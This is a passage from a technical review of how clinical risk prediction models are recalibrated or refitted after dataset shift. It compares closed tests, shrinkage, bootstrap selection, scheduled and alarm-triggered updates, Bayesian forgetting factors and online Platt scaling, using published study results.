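### Significant changes that hardly help

Of Vergouwe and colleagues' other two examples, one concerns death within six months of a brain injury and the other serious bacterial infection in children with fever. The table shows how well calibrated the original models were in the new patients and compares logistic recalibration with refitting by R², a measure of overall performance on which 1 is perfect. The R² values for refitting are corrected for overfitting.

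| What the model predicts | New patients | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Closed test's choice | R², logistic recalibration | R², refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indolent prostate cancer | 278 | 2.58 | 1.01 | New intercept | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Refitting | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Serious infection | 2,019 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 |

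A change in the outcome rate is not enough to identify the type of shift, as the brain injury model shows. Developers fitted the model to patients in drug trials, about a quarter of whom died. In the new patients, from a European survey, 34% died, yet the calibration intercept was almost exactly 0, meaning that the predictions were still right on average. The model's inputs already accounted for the higher death rate, as they would under covariate shift. Correcting for label shift because the death rate had risen would have made the predictions too high.

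The closed test selected refitting for both of these models, but the benefit was tiny. In each case the AUROC rose by 0.01, and R² was no better than with logistic recalibration. The differences between the old and new coefficients had little effect on the predictions, though they were probably real, since the last comparison gave a statistic of 18 with 7 degrees of freedom for brain injury and 33 with 11 for infection.

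*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* found a similar pattern after extending the closed test to outcomes with more than two categories. The model predicts the outcome of a pregnancy that an ultrasound scan can't locate. The test selected refitting for newer patients at the same hospital and for those at another hospital, even though discrimination was already very good and improved only mildly. According to the paper, one likely reason the test selected refitting is that the samples were large.

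With enough patients, the closed test will select refitting for almost any real model, because the coefficients never stay exactly the same. This does little harm to the predictions, since a large update set also makes the new coefficients precise, but it means the choice can't be used to judge how serious a shift was. Davis and colleagues criticize selection tests more broadly, because the tests detect statistically significant differences rather than clinically significant ones and don't check whether the chosen update restores performance enough. They suggest scoring candidate updates with more weight on errors near the thresholds at which doctors act.

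### An unstable choice

With a moderate amount of data, the choice can depend on which patients happen to be in the update set. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2*, applied the closed test to two models that predict death soon after catheter-based heart valve replacement, using records of 6,177 Dutch patients, 280 of whom died within 30 days.

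The French model, FRANCE-2, predicted an average risk of death of 7.4%, but 4.5% of the patients died. The closed test selected a new intercept for this model in the full data. Al-Farra and colleagues then repeated the procedure in 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original patients. The test selected a new intercept in 339 samples, logistic recalibration in 33 and refitting in 628. For the American model, ACC-TAVI, it selected refitting in the full data and in 958 of the samples.

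Bootstrap samples exaggerate the case for refitting because each one adds chance variation to that already in the original patient data, which makes the coefficients seem to have changed more than they have. The 628 samples therefore show that the original choice was close, but not that it was wrong.

FRANCE-2 had an AUROC of 0.60 before the update and 0.63 in the bootstrap validation of the update. A new intercept can't change the AUROC, but it rose because the validation tested the whole updating procedure, which usually refitted the model. When Al-Farra and colleagues instead updated the models on patients from 2013 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2017, the AUROC was 0.61 for FRANCE-2 and 0.65 for ACC-TAVI. They attribute ACC-TAVI's advantage to being less affected by changes over time, but the confidence intervals (0.53 to 0.67 for FRANCE-2 and 0.58 to 0.72 for ACC-TAVI) overlap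 too much to be sure that it was better.

One way to make the choice less critical is to shrink the refitted coefficients. Su and colleagues describe shrinking them towards zero or towards their values after logistic recalibration. The second option amounts to

new coefficient = recalibrated value + s × (refitted value − recalibrated value)

where s lies between 0 and 1. In the brain injury model, the coefficient for each ten years of age was 0.35 after logistic recalibration and 0.42 after refitting, so s = 0.5 would give about 0.39. A small update set calls for a small s, and a larger one allows s to approach 1. The model can then move gradually from recalibration to refitting as evidence accumulates, instead of switching when a p-value crosses 5%.

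Simulations by Vergouwe and colleagues suggest that shrinkage matters at least as much as the choice of update. The table gives the average squared error of the coefficients when there are five outcomes per coefficient.

| Model | Refitting | Closed test | Refitting with shrinkage | Closed test with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Brain injury | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
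| Serious infection | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

In all three cases, shrinkage alone reduced the error more than the closed test alone, and combining them reduced it most. However, the simulated patients followed the existing model exactly, so the best decision was always to keep that model, which favours a cautious test. If the coefficients had changed, the closed test would sometimes have kept the old ones by mistake, and its advantage would have been smaller.

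### A test that works for random forests

The closed test requires counting a model's parameters. A random forest has no fixed list of coefficients, and even a regression with shrinkage has no obvious number of degrees of freedom, which is why Vergouwe and colleagues left shrinkage out of the test. In 2019, Davis and colleagues published a nonparametric alternative that compares updates by how accurately they predict, so it applies to machine learning models as well as regressions.

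The bootstrap provides the protection against overfitting. It works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the update set. On average, about 37% of the patients don't appear in it.
2. Apply every candidate update, from no change to refitting, using only the patients in the sample.
3. Measure the accuracy of each updated model on the patients left out.
4. Repeat this many times to find out how much the accuracy varies by chance.
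5. Select the simplest update that isn't clearly less accurate than the best one.

Fitting peculiarities of the patients in the sample does not raise an update's accuracy in the third step, because that step tests the update on patients left out of the fitting. In the prostate example, the biopsy coefficient that changed sign would have improved the fit for the men used to estimate it and probably worsened the predictions for the others. The last step favors simpler updates. If the update set is small, the accuracies vary widely, so refitting has to be much more accurate than a simpler update before the test selects it.

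Davis and colleagues tried the test on simulated populations with different kinds of shift. The recommendations mostly followed the theory:

| Simulated shift | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Different case mix | No update or modest recalibration |
| Different outcome rate | New intercept |
| Different effects of the inputs | Refitting |

The recommended updates left the models at least as well calibrated as more complex updates did. The result for case mix also makes sense, because covariate shift leaves an exact model calibrated but exposes the errors of an approximate one, and modest recalibration can reduce those errors.

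These scenarios each involve one kind of shift, so they are simpler than most real ones, such as heart surgery, where several kinds occurred together. They can show that the test responds sensibly to each kind alone, but not how well it balances several at once when the update set is small.

The test was less successful with two models for patients admitted to VA hospitals. When the update sets were small, it recommended simpler updates than might have been ideal, judging by the models' later performance. Davis and colleagues describe the test as conservative. It favors simpler updates to avoid overfitting, because a small update set can't show whether a large apparent change in a coefficient is real. If the test recommends a new intercept after three months, the team should therefore run it again when more outcomes are available, instead of assuming that the other coefficients are still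 right.

### Which patients belong in the update set?

Including earlier patients gives a team more outcomes for an update, but those patients may predate the shift. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes this trade-off for Covid-19. With a short window of recent patients, a model can adapt to rapid changes, but the sample may be too small for some updates. With a long window, the model may adapt too slowly. The developers chose the latest 2,000 patients, partly by using formulas for the sample size that a logistic regression needs.

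The trade-off affects refitting most. If the hospital collects ten months of data to refit its 12 coefficients and the death rate falls from 5% to 4% halfway through, the update set has an average rate of 4.5%. The refitted model will already be wrong for current patients when it goes into use. An intercept estimated from the last four months would match the current death rate more closely, but its confidence interval would be wider. The team could also refit on all ten months and then correct the intercept using the last four.

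The update set also has to represent the patients on whom the model will be used, as Vergouwe and colleagues assume. Following up every death but only some of the survivors saves effort, but it creates an artificial label shift. Deaths become more common in the update set, while the typical profiles of those who died and those who survived stay the same, so the updated model's intercept is too high. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, which compares the three updates with between 250 and 4,000 outcomes, avoids this problem by drawing its update sets without regard to who had attempted suicide.

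Repeated testing also makes unnecessary updates more likely. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* notes that researchers had used the closed test to move models to new populations rather than to update them regularly. The test's 5% limit on unnecessary updates applies to a single use. A hospital that ran it on each month's new patients would have about a 46% chance of at least one unnecessary update in a year, as with any monthly test at the 5% level. The risk is higher still if the team reuses the patients who triggered an alarm. Those patients were selected because the model did badly on them, so even a model that was still correct would fail the first comparison more than 5% of the time.

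### What does the chosen update reveal about the shift?

Guo and colleagues wrote that maintenance strategies that don't detect degradation rely on knowledge or assumptions about the cause of a shift. Selection tests considerably reduce that reliance. An analyst with only the new inputs must assume a form of shift before correcting anything, but an analyst who also has outcomes can see which of several forms fits. In the marker example, with enough outcomes, the tests would select no update after the covariate shift, a new intercept after the label shift, and a new marker coefficient after the new treatment, even if nobody knew about the treatment.

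But the tests indicate the form of the error, not its cause. A new intercept suits both label shift and a general improvement in surgery, and a test may also select it because the update set was too small to justify a more extensive change. When Al-Farra and colleagues updated ACC-TAVI, some of the correction may have reflected a different definition of the outcome rather than a change in the patients, because the original model predicted death in hospital and theirs predicted death within 30 days.

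Knowing the cause of a shift is still useful because it can reduce the data needed to choose an update. If a hospital knows that a disease has become more common but otherwise looks the same, it can calculate the new intercept from the overall outcome rate, or estimate that rate from unlabelled patients with the method of Lipton and colleagues. Otherwise, it has to wait for enough individual outcomes to rule out other explanations. Knowing the cause also helps a team judge how long a correction will remain valid. A permanent improvement in surgery justifies a lower intercept for years, while a temporary outbreak justifies a higher one only until it ends.

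The tests also can't select an update that nobody put on the list. After the fault that delayed blood test results, both tests might select a new intercept, which would be the wrong fix. Refitting with the same inputs wouldn't solve the problem either, because the model receives the same value for a missing result as for a normal one. An engineer who knew about the delay could add an input that marks late results. The refitted model could then raise the predicted risk only for patients with late results, and the correction would stop automatically once the fault was fixed.

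## Is it better to update on a schedule or after an alarm?

A team can use a test to choose the type of update, but it still has to decide when to run the test. The team can update the model on fixed dates, as QRISK's developers do every year, or wait until monitoring raises an alarm.

Updating on a schedule doesn't depend on a detector or a person noticing a problem first. The American College of Surgeons retrains its model for comparing the quality of surgery every six months, according to Davis and colleagues. Without fixed dates, a model can easily become outdated. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) gives the example of the American score for allocating donor lungs, which was adopted in 2005 and revised only in 2010 and 2015, although transplant patients were becoming older and sicker.

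Updating after an alarm avoids changing a model that still works, and it can happen before the next scheduled date. The time saved depends on the number of outcomes and the size of the change. After a sudden change, a team with a yearly schedule waits six months on average for the next update. If that update uses the past year's patients, about half of them predate the change, so it corrects only about half of the error. At the hospital with 500 patients a month, a well-chosen alarm detects a fall in the death rate from 5% to 4% after about five months, only about a month sooner than the average scheduled update. An alarm saves much more time when the change is larger or the data come from a national health system.

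### Frequent recalibration and frequent refitting

*Improved Prediction by Dynamic Modeling* (Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) compared six ways of updating the original EuroSCORE on Dutch heart surgery data from 2007 to 2012. The methods were a new intercept, logistic recalibration, refitting, refitting with shrinkage, a test to choose among these, and a Bayesian method. Each update used one or three years of data and was tested on the following year's patients.

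All six methods predicted average risk more accurately than the original EuroSCORE, and they differed little in calibration slope and discrimination. But in small groups, such as patients who had an aortic valve replaced, extensive updating on one year of data gave worse predictions than the original score, which was more than ten years old. Siregar and colleagues recommend using several years of data or a Bayesian approach for such groups.

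Schnellinger and colleagues tested much more frequent updates. They built a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data from 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, 17.8% of whom died. They applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2% of whom died. They updated the model every quarter and tested it on the next quarter's patients. The table compares updates based on the latest quarter alone with those based on the latest two years.

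| Quarterly update | AUROC, one quarter of data | Slope, one quarter of data | AUROC, two years of data | Slope, two years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| Closed test | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Refitting | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

(Recalibration changes the AUROC slightly here because the figure pools patients from all quarters, and each quarter had its own correction.)

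Refitting on one quarter of data made the model's calibration much worse. An average quarter had 60 deaths and refitting estimated 15 parameters, so there were four deaths per parameter. The closed test offered limited protection against such refits, since it led to changes in 12 of the 24 quarters and five of those changes were refits. Recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, while quarterly refitting left it at 0.118.

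According to the paper's abstract, more frequent updating worked better regardless of the strategy. But when each refit used only the data collected since the last one, less frequent refitting worked better. The slope rose from 0.02 with quarterly refits to 0.57 with refits every two years. Frequent refitting did seem to help when the amount of data was the same, because quarterly refits on the latest two years of data gave a slope of 0.76.

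Every schedule in the study also used outcomes sooner than a real team could. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model on patients who had a transplant in one quarter and applied it to patients in the next, but one-year survival takes a year to observe, so a real team would have had to use outcomes from patients treated at least a year earlier.

### Updating a model that has not drifted

Unnecessary updates can worsen a model's calibration. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations, with 600 datasets per scenario, in which analysts could update a model of three-month survival every quarter. When the event rate stayed at 5% a year and nothing else changed, every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their targets than not updating did.

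This happens because each update adds random error from the data it is fitted to. A new intercept estimated from D deaths has a standard error of roughly 1/√D. The hospital with 500 patients a month records about 75 deaths a quarter, so the intercept's standard error is about 0.12. If the model was exactly right before, a quarterly recalibration typically makes the predicted odds about 12% too high or too low.

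The same calculation supports updating before there is enough evidence for an alarm. On average, a new intercept reduces the squared error in the log-odds if the model's existing error is larger than the standard error of the correction. Suppose the death rate falls from 5% to 4%, so the model overestimates the odds by 26%. After one quarter, a significance test at the 5% level would miss the fall more than half the time. A new intercept based on that quarter would still usually improve the predictions, because it would typically leave the odds off by only about 13%. Requiring strong evidence for an alarm avoids unnecessary changes but delays some useful ones.

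Scheduled updating did well in the simulations with a changing event rate. As the rate fell from 5% to 2% a year, the intercept of the unchanged model moved further from zero each quarter, while that of the model updated quarterly stayed close to zero. The study also included seven hypothetical analysts who each updated the model once, at different times during the year. Their models were well calibrated at some points but worse overall than those updated quarterly.

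A new treatment was harder to handle. In one version of the simulation, with different patients each month, the intercept of the unchanged model fell to between −0.58 and −1.18. Quarterly recalibration kept it between −0.25 and −0.33, and quarterly refitting kept it within 0.02 of zero. But when doctors also gave the treatment to patients with a rare condition, there were often too few events for the scheduled refit. Refitting succeeded in 5% of the datasets in the second quarter and in 32% by the fourth. In that case, recalibration gave better intercepts than refitting whenever possible.

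### Direct comparisons of schedules and alarms

Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024), in *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, compared the two policies on a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. They used a British registry with records of 9,933 people and ran both policies once a year for ten years.

Under the scheduled policy, they estimated several Bayesian updates every year. They adopted one if it was better than the current model on at least one performance measure and not clearly worse on the others. Under the alarm policy, they recalibrated or refitted the model if any of these things happened:

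- The C-index, a version of the AUROC for survival data, fell by at least 2%.
- The Brier score rose by at least 0.01.
- The calibration intercept or slope was more than 0.1 from its target.
- A new input became available.

The scheduled policy changed the model in nine of the ten years, and the alarm policy changed it in six. New inputs alone prompted three of those six changes, and the other three followed a fall in performance. The alarm policy left the model unchanged from year 4 to year 7, and the table gives the calibration intercepts for those years.

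| Year | Schedule, before the update | Schedule, after the update | Alarm policy, no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In three of the four years, the scheduled update moved the intercept further from zero. The differences are small, and each test set contained only a quarter of one year's patients, so chance could easily explain them. Still, these results give no sign that the extra updates helped. Calibration also got worse when Tanner and colleagues made the alarm more sensitive.

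The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the scheduled policy used Bayesian updates and the alarm policy used recalibration and refitting. The alarm policy also checked the model only once a year, so it couldn't trigger an update between scheduled dates. In most years, the model was better calibrated under either policy than without updating.

Updating after an alarm worked better than yearly refitting in two studies by Davis's group, though these studies also changed more than the timing. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes one of them, on kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Over six years, the alarm-based policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. This gave better calibration than retraining every year or keeping the original model, which overestimated risk. The earlier study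 used a statistical test to choose the updates. This mostly led to occasional recalibration, and the predictions were better calibrated than those from yearly refitting or no updating. The advantage in both studies may have come from recalibrating instead of refitting.

The case for an alarm is strongest when a disease changes rapidly and there are many outcomes. The Covid-19 models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covered 25,677 patients in New York after the models were developed. Survival to 28 days was 77% among the earlier patients and 89% among the later ones. The main model's predictions were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points without updates, and by 1.6 points with logistic recalibration whenever the average error passed 3 points. The study also included a Bayesian regression that updated after every 500 patients.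 Its average error was 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for a similar regression with alarm-based recalibration, but the two differed in method as well as timing.

These studies provide more evidence about what to update than about when. Recalibration was fairly safe at any frequency, but refitting was safe only with plenty of data. A hospital could therefore recalibrate on a schedule, keep an alarm for sudden changes between scheduled updates, and refit only when it has collected enough outcomes.

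### What a schedule still assumes

Updating on a schedule doesn't require anyone to detect degradation, which is one of the needs that Guo and colleagues identified. It still requires outcome data, which can be old. The cystic fibrosis model predicts five-year survival, so an update in 2011 relies on patients whose risk factors doctors recorded in 2006.

A schedule also assumes that the patients in the update set resemble the patients who come next. That assumption failed badly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The study with the seven imaginary analysts also updated a model of the risk of catching and dying of Covid-19, using records of a million British adults. The original model used data from January to April 2020. The table gives the observed-to-expected ratio, calculated from the calibration intercept, for the three months after each update.

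| Data for the update | Test period | Recalibrated | Refitted | Never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2020 | August–October 2020 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| August–October 2020 | November 2020–January 2021 | 24 | 0.96 | 1.75 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | February–April 2021 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The model recalibrated to the quiet late summer of 2020 predicted one death for every 24 that occurred in the winter wave. The original model, based on the first wave, was much closer. From February to April 2021, after the peak of the winter wave, the original model had the best overall calibration for the first time. Refitting probably did well in the winter because the refitted model had a new input, the current rate of cases in each region, which let its predictions rise with infections, before deaths rose.

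A team that waits for an alarm still relies on this assumption, because it still has to update on recent patients. The alarm can only help the team find out sooner that the assumption has failed. In the last year of the cystic fibrosis study, the previous year's models overestimated risk under both policies, with observed-to-expected ratios of about 0.73 for the schedule and 0.81 for the alarm. New drugs had greatly improved survival, and updating on earlier patients could not have fully accounted for that. Tanner and colleagues suggest that news of an important treatment should trigger an update, because performance may not fall noticeably while few patients receive the treatment.

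### How much recent data to use

A simple model of an intercept correction shows how to balance recent data against a large enough sample. Suppose the log-odds of death drift by r a month, and an intercept estimated from one month of patients has variance v. If the team uses the last m months, its data are on average m/2 months old, so

expected squared error = (r × m ÷ 2)² + v ÷ m

The first term is the error from outdated patients and the second is chance variation. The sum is smallest when

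m = ∛(2v ÷ r²)

At the hospital with 500 patients a month and a 5% death rate, v is about 0.04. The original EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected ratio fell by about 7% a year, which corresponds to r = 0.006. With these values, the best window is about 13 months. It would be about three months if risk changed ten times as fast, or if there were a hundred times as many patients at the same rate of drift.

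Refitting needs a longer window. With 12 coefficients and an intercept, the chance variation in the predictions is about 13 times as large, so the best window for the slow drift grows to about 31 months. This fits the Dutch and American results, where refitting did better with two or three years of data than with data from a short period. The calculation ignores label delay and assumes steady drift that affects everyone equally, so it's only a rough guide.

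After a sudden change, the old data may be useless, and the question becomes how long to collect new data before retraining. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a method called CALIPER for streams of measurements, such as the readings of car sensors. It tests whether the data since the alarm already show a regular pattern, without retraining the model:

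1. Predict the newest measurement from earlier moments since the alarm, by a regression that gives more weight to moments resembling the present one.
2. Repeat this with different settings, from equal weights to a strong preference for the most similar moments.
3. Add up each setting's errors as new measurements arrive.
4. Retrain the model once a stronger preference for similar moments never increases the total error.

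The last step makes sense if similar situations lead to similar next steps, as they do in many physical systems. To prevent the method from relying on a handful of moments, it also requires a minimum effective sample size. If w is the weight of each moment under the strongest preference and d is the number of variables, the requirement is

(sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²) ≥ 3 × (d + 1)

With five car sensors, this means the equivalent of at least 18 equally weighted moments.

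The table compares CALIPER with retraining after a fixed number of measurements. It shows the mean squared error with ADWIN as the drift detector.

| Data and model | CALIPER | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement, neural network | 7.1 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 11.0 |
| Chemical plant, neural network | 1.79 | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 |
| Chemical plant, kernel regression | 2.06 | 1.85 | 2.12 | 2.75 |
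| Car sensors, kernel regression | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.96 |

The best fixed number of measurements to wait for varied from case to case, and a poor choice could more than double the error. CALIPER was usually close to the best, but on the chemical plant data with kernel regression, waiting for 128 measurements was clearly better. This contradicts the claim by Fujiwara and colleagues that CALIPER consistently matches or beats the best fixed number.

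CALIPER doesn't transfer directly to a model of surgical deaths. One patient's condition doesn't determine the next patient's, so the local regressions have no sequence to predict. CALIPER also measures how predictable the inputs are, not how many deaths the hospital has recorded. A hospital has to base its decision on the number of outcomes and the number of parameters it wants to estimate.

### What updates do to differences between groups

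Most updates correct the average error in a whole population, which can introduce an error in a smaller group. Suppose 91% of surgical patients are men, and men and women have the same risk of death. Men's risk then falls by 20% while women's stays the same. The overall observed-to-expected ratio becomes 0.82, and the team multiplies every predicted risk by 0.82. Predictions for men are now almost right. Predictions for women were correct before the update, but now 22% more women die than the model predicts.

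Davis and colleagues measured such differences in their VA surgical models with and without alarm-based recalibration. Accuracy here is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a fixed risk threshold.

| Difference | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women and men, readmission | Grew | Returned close to its initial size |
| Accuracy for women and men, death | Grew | Grew less |
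| Accuracy for women and men, pneumonia | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Accuracy for Black and White patients, pneumonia | Grew | Still grew |
| Calibration for women and men, pneumonia | Shrank | Stayed about the same |

The difference in calibration between two groups can shrink because the model gets worse for one of them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, which made the two groups more alike. Recalibration improved the predictions for men more than for women, so the difference was larger than in the unchanged model. Judged by the difference alone, the update would look harmful, even though it improved calibration.

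The pneumonia model's results for Black and White patients are a clearer cause for concern. Accuracy fell for both groups, but more for Black patients. Updating the model raised accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap that had emerged. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and didn't correct for their many comparisons, so individual results may be due to chance.

These effects come from fitting one correction to everybody, so updating on a schedule would not avoid them. A team can compare candidate updates within each group before adopting one, but each group has fewer outcomes, which makes the comparison less reliable. Fitting a separate correction for each group would have the same problem.

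### Updates that only look better

A team that tries many updates and keeps the best one tends to overestimate its benefit. Suppose 20 candidate updates are all exactly as good as the current model, and chance moves each one's measured gain by about 1 percentage point. If these errors are independent, the best candidate will appear almost 2 points better, but this gain will disappear when the team applies the update to new patients.

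Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often accepted updates are false improvements, meaning that they do no better than the current model on data that played no part in fitting or choosing them. The paper also proposed a stricter rule for accepting updates and compared it with the simple rule of accepting any update with a positive measured gain. Across five collections of datasets, between 13% and 26% of the updates accepted under the simple rule were false improvements. Among those with a measured gain of at most half a percentage point, the share was between 38% and 64%.

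BRIDGE separates the data that choose an update from the data that judge it:

1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and measure its gain on the third.
3. Repeat this so that each part serves once as the test, then combine the results.
4. Resample the combined results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance.
5. Accept an update only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least about 95% of the resamples.

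If the gain passes, BRIDGE chooses the final candidate using all three parts. On 11 datasets not used to develop it, BRIDGE reduced false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1% of accepted updates.

However, BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on these datasets, the simple rule accepted about 60 updates that really improved performance by more than 0.005, while BRIDGE accepted about 25. Keeping a third of the labelled cases for a final test led to only about 13 such updates being accepted, with a rate of false improvements (1.3%) similar to BRIDGE's. A corrected t-test that also chose and judged candidates on different data accepted about 30, with 2.3% false improvements. Choosing and judging candidates on different data therefore seems more important than the particular rule.

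In 12 clinical tasks, none of the 1,199 updates accepted by BRIDGE was a false improvement, whereas 20% of those accepted by the simple rule were. But the tasks came from only six data sources, and the difference was not statistically significant when Sunaryono compared sources instead of tasks. Much of the benefit may also have come from starting with an unsuitable threshold. The original models flagged patients with a risk above 50%, but the measure of clinical benefit was based on acting above 20%. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

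BRIDGE guards against luck but not against further drift. Sunaryono split each dataset at random, so the final test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to choose the update. In the pandemic example, the late-summer recalibration could have passed such a test and still failed in winter. A team should also test updates on patients from a later period, as Siregar and colleagues did. BRIDGE also can't directly check whether predicted risks are calibrated, because it evaluates yes-or-no classifications.

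American regulation also affects which updates are practical for software that counts as a medical device. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get approval for changes in advance. The plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their expected benefits and risks. A change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new application. Such a plan could cover recalibration every year or after a specified alarm. Adding an input that marks late blood test results might need a new application if the manufacturer had not foreseen the fault.

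## Can continuous adaptation do without detection and assumptions?

A model updated on a schedule or after an alarm stays the same between updates. A third family of methods adjusts the model slightly after every outcome. These methods don't require anyone to detect that the predictions have become worse or to specify what changed, so they are the strongest challenge to the observation by Guo and colleagues that maintenance generally needs one or the other.

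### Bayesian dynamic updating

A Bayesian analysis represents each coefficient by a probability distribution, which is wide if the coefficient is uncertain. The prior is the distribution before new data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Dynamic updating repeats three steps:

1. Use yesterday's posterior as today's prior.
2. Divide the prior's variance by a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1, so that older patients count for a little less.
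3. When a new outcome arrives, combine it with the prior by Bayes' rule to get a new posterior.

Without the second step, old evidence would pile up until new patients hardly moved the coefficients. With it, the amount of information settles at a constant level. If P is the total information (the inverse of the variance) and each patient adds i, then

P = λP + i, and therefore P = i ÷ (1 − λ)

The model always uses the equivalent of about 1/(1 − λ) patients' data, weighting the newest patients most heavily. This is 100 patients for λ = 0.99 and about 3,300 for λ = 0.9997.

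Hickey and colleagues used data from more than 300,000 heart operations to compare a dynamic model of this kind with no updating, periodic refitting and a rolling window of recent data. The dynamic model is attractive partly because it changes smoothly, whereas a yearly revision like QRISK's can change a patient's calculated risk overnight. But Hickey and colleagues accepted periodic refitting as an alternative, so their study is not evidence that updating has to be continuous.

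In *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues tested the predictions more directly at one Manchester hospital. They started with data on 3,021 heart operations from 2009 to 2011, including 92 deaths, and compared four models on 7,749 later operations. A Bayesian model that updated after every patient ranked patients best, with an AUROC of 0.778, and was about as well calibrated as a model recalibrated once a year. The better ranking may therefore come from re-estimating the coefficients, which recalibration doesn't do, rather than from updating continuously.

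The worst of the four models had an intercept that changed linearly over time, with the trend estimated from the first three years. Its calibration intercept was −0.69, so it overestimated the odds of death by a factor of about two. Here, explicitly assuming a linear drift gave worse results than ignoring the drift.

The 2018 review *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* found 11 papers on such methods and no dynamic model in clinical use. One obstacle is validation, because the model has changed by the time users read the results. Jenkins and colleagues tested each prediction before its outcome entered the model. This evaluates the updating procedure rather than any single version of the model.

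### What the forgetting factor assumes

Choosing λ means guessing how fast risk will drift. If the hospital with 500 patients a month and a 5% death rate updates only the intercept, the error comes from outdated patients and chance, as it does with a fixed window of recent months. The estimate lags by about r × N, where r is the drift per patient and N = 1/(1 − λ). Chance adds a variance of about 21/(2N), where 21 is the variance of an estimate from a single patient. The table gives the typical total error in the log-odds.

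| λ | Effective sample | No drift | Drift at the EuroSCORE's pace | Ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.9997 | 3,300 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

The best λ depends on the pace of drift. At the EuroSCORE's pace, 0.9997 is the best of the four values and leaves the odds off by about 7%. If risk changes ten times as fast, the same λ leaves them off by about 50%.

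Jenkins and colleagues also used 0.9997, but they chose it to make the effective sample about as large as their original dataset, which covered roughly three years of operations at their hospital. They acknowledge that it may not have been the best choice. The 2018 review mentions one study that used 0.99 and another that tried several values. These values are hard to interpret without their units, since 0.99 applied per patient gives an effective sample of 100 patients, while 0.99 applied per month gives 100 months of data.

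A computer can choose the discount at each update by checking which value would have best predicted past outcomes. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, this takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that the recent pace of change will continue.

Sudden changes are a bigger problem, because the methods in the review assume that coefficients change gradually. Suppose the death rate falls overnight from 5% to 4%. With λ = 0.9997, patients from before the fall still have 47% of the weight after 2,500 new patients, so the model predicts about 4.5%. A well-chosen CUSUM chart would typically signal at about that point, and the team could then discard the older patients' data. The review cites a suggestion to lower λ when a sudden change happens, but this requires detecting the change.

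### Online recalibration with guarantees

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, did this for logistic recalibration, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling. Their method adjusts the intercept and slope after every outcome, much as the calibration-curve detector of Davis and colleagues does, but uses the result to correct the next prediction instead of raising an alarm.

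The guarantee limits the method's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed recalibration, chosen with hindsight. Loss here is the negative log-likelihood. If the original predictions all lie between 1% and 99%, one version of the method satisfies

regret after T patients ≤ 22 × B × ln(B × T)

where B limits the size of the intercept and slope. Divided by T, this approaches zero, so in the long run the method does at least about as well as the best fixed recalibration under any shift.

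A long-run guarantee takes a very long time to become useful at a single hospital. With B = 2 and 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.044 per patient. Correcting a model that predicts 5% when the true rate is 4% reduces the loss by about 0.001 per patient. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out that the method makes this model worse, although worst-case bounds usually overstate the damage.

A fixed recalibration is also a weak standard when risk keeps changing. If the model predicts 5% while the true risk is 3% one year and 7% the next, the best fixed recalibration leaves the predictions at 5%. Leaving the model alone would therefore satisfy the guarantee, even though its predictions were wrong in both years.

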